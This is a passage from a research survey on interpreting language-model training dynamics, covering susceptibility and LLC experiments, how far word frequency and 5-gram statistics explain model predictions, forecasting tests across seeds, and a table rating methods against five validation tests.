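They trained 100 new models on each version of the data and tested them on the excluded strings. A model that follows the nesting rule rejects these strings, and one that follows the counting rule accepts them.

| Training data | Average share of excluded strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.4% |
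| More strings with almost equal numbers | 49.7% |

Both changes had the predicted effect on behaviour, even though the added strings gave no evidence about which rule was right. But the explanation held for only one of them. Adding almost nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution almost unchanged, as expected. Adding strings with almost equal numbers should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered both LLCs, the nesting solution's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear formula.

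The evidence comes from simple tasks and small models, and the method requires a lot of computation. Collecting enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet propose training another model to predict the susceptibilities.

### How much do simple statistics explain?

A mode might reflect only which words are common or which words usually follow each other. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) measures how far such statistics can predict a model's behaviour. The 1,418 checkpoints it analyses include some from Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, from models based on GPT-2, and from 18 models trained for the study. Twelve of the 18 use Mamba or RWKV, two alternatives to the transformer.

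At each checkpoint, they recorded the probability the model gave to more than 110,000 English words in sentences from the web. They excluded sentences that appeared in the training data. They then fitted the logarithms of these probabilities with three simple quantities:

$$\log p \approx c_0 + c_1 \log p_1 + c_2 \log p_5 + c_3 s.$$

*p*₁ is the word's overall frequency in a large body of text. The 5-gram probability *p*₅ is how often the word follows the preceding four words in that text, or fewer preceding words if the full sequence is missing. The similarity *s* compares the word's meaning with the average meaning of the words before it, using vectors from a separate model.

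This formula fit best early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence, and explained between 86% and 98% of the variance at that point, depending on the model. The fit then got worse as frequency became less important and the 5-gram probability more important. Except in roughly the first hundred steps, though, the formula always explained at least half of the variance.

Across the 18 models that Michaelov and colleagues trained, log-probabilities from different seeds and architectures correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. A mode that reappears with new seeds, or even in a different architecture, may therefore reflect only the statistics of the text.

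These results should make one sceptical of any mode that covers a large share of ordinary text, especially early in training. But they don't show that models use only these statistics. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will give "Paris" a high probability after "capital of France is". 5-gram counts will too, so a strong correlation could arise whether the model has learned the fact or only the statistics.

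The choice of text also matters. Michaelov and colleagues used single sentences with no capital letters after the first word, and only words that every model treats as one token. This excludes most names, words split into several tokens, and repetition from earlier sentences, which are the cases where induction heads are most useful.

A rare ability could also barely affect the explained variance. Suppose an ability raises the log-probability of one word in 10,000 by 4.5, and the log-probabilities have a variance of 6. The improvement accounts for only about 0.03% of that variance, so a formula that explained 98% could still miss the ability entirely. The fit also got worse mainly in the largest Pythia models late in training, when they began to do better on benchmarks than the smaller ones. Michaelov and colleagues think these models were probably using more complex cues by then.

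One reply to the deflationary reading is that using simple statistics is also a learned ability. A newly initialised model has no information about which words are common, and it has to develop a mechanism for predicting familiar sequences. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads and similar attention heads form only after a model has learned to predict n-grams, the short word sequences common in its training data. Learning n-grams may therefore be a step towards later abilities. Relying on n-grams can also matter for safety, because larger models sometimes predict a familiar sequence even when it is wrong.

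This reply is right, but it supports only a modest label for the mode. If word frequency explains a mode, the researcher can say that the model learned which words are common, but not that it learned to track the people in a story. A developer looking for unexpected capabilities would learn little from such a mode.

She can check this by predicting each token's loading from the same three quantities, fitting the formula on half the tokens and testing it on the rest. If it predicts the loadings well, the mode probably doesn't need a more elaborate explanation. If the forty name endings still stand out after she subtracts the predictions, the theme of repeated names becomes more credible. She should also compare the PC-over-time curve with simulated random walks, since these statistics don't rule out an artefact of the projection.

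Wang, Baker and colleagues built a similar control into their definition of an induction pattern. They counted a repeated pair of tokens only if the second token followed the first no more than 5% of the time in general. Common pairs of tokens therefore can't easily explain why these patterns separate from other text, although longer sequences could still contribute.

### Forecasting a new task

Training runs with different seeds also allow a fair test of forecasting. Within one run, nearly every measure of progress predicts performance on nearly every task, because most things improve as training continues. But two runs of the same size can have similar overall losses while a particular ability appears much earlier in one than in the other. A mode that tracks the ability should predict in which run it appears first.

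Suppose a researcher has ten runs, and the forty name endings improve early in five of them. Before testing, she predicts that these five will also be the first to complete invented names in new stories. She would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking the right five by luck. If she could have picked the same five from the overall loss, the mode has not improved her prediction.

Carroll and colleagues came closest to this with their regression transformers, where the turns in PC2 coincided with the best performance on new tasks. But they compared the two afterwards, and they already knew from earlier work what to expect.

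The table applies the five tests to individual findings because one method can produce both meaningful and meaningless modes. "Partly" means the evidence favours the finding but doesn't complete the test.

| Method and finding | Description predicts other examples | Returns in new analyses | Forecasts a new task | Targeted change works | Beats simple explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint trajectory PCA: memorisation or ridge regression | Not tried | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
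| Clustering ordinary losses: carrying in addition | Failed | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| POLCA: carrying in addition | Passed, using known labels | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Partly |
| POLCA: grammar in Wikipedia | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| Gradient clustering: numbered lists | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
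| Susceptibilities: induction | Passed, using a known pattern | Passed | Not tried | Partly | Partly |
| Susceptibilities: spacing fin | Partly | Passed | Not tried | Partly | Not tried |
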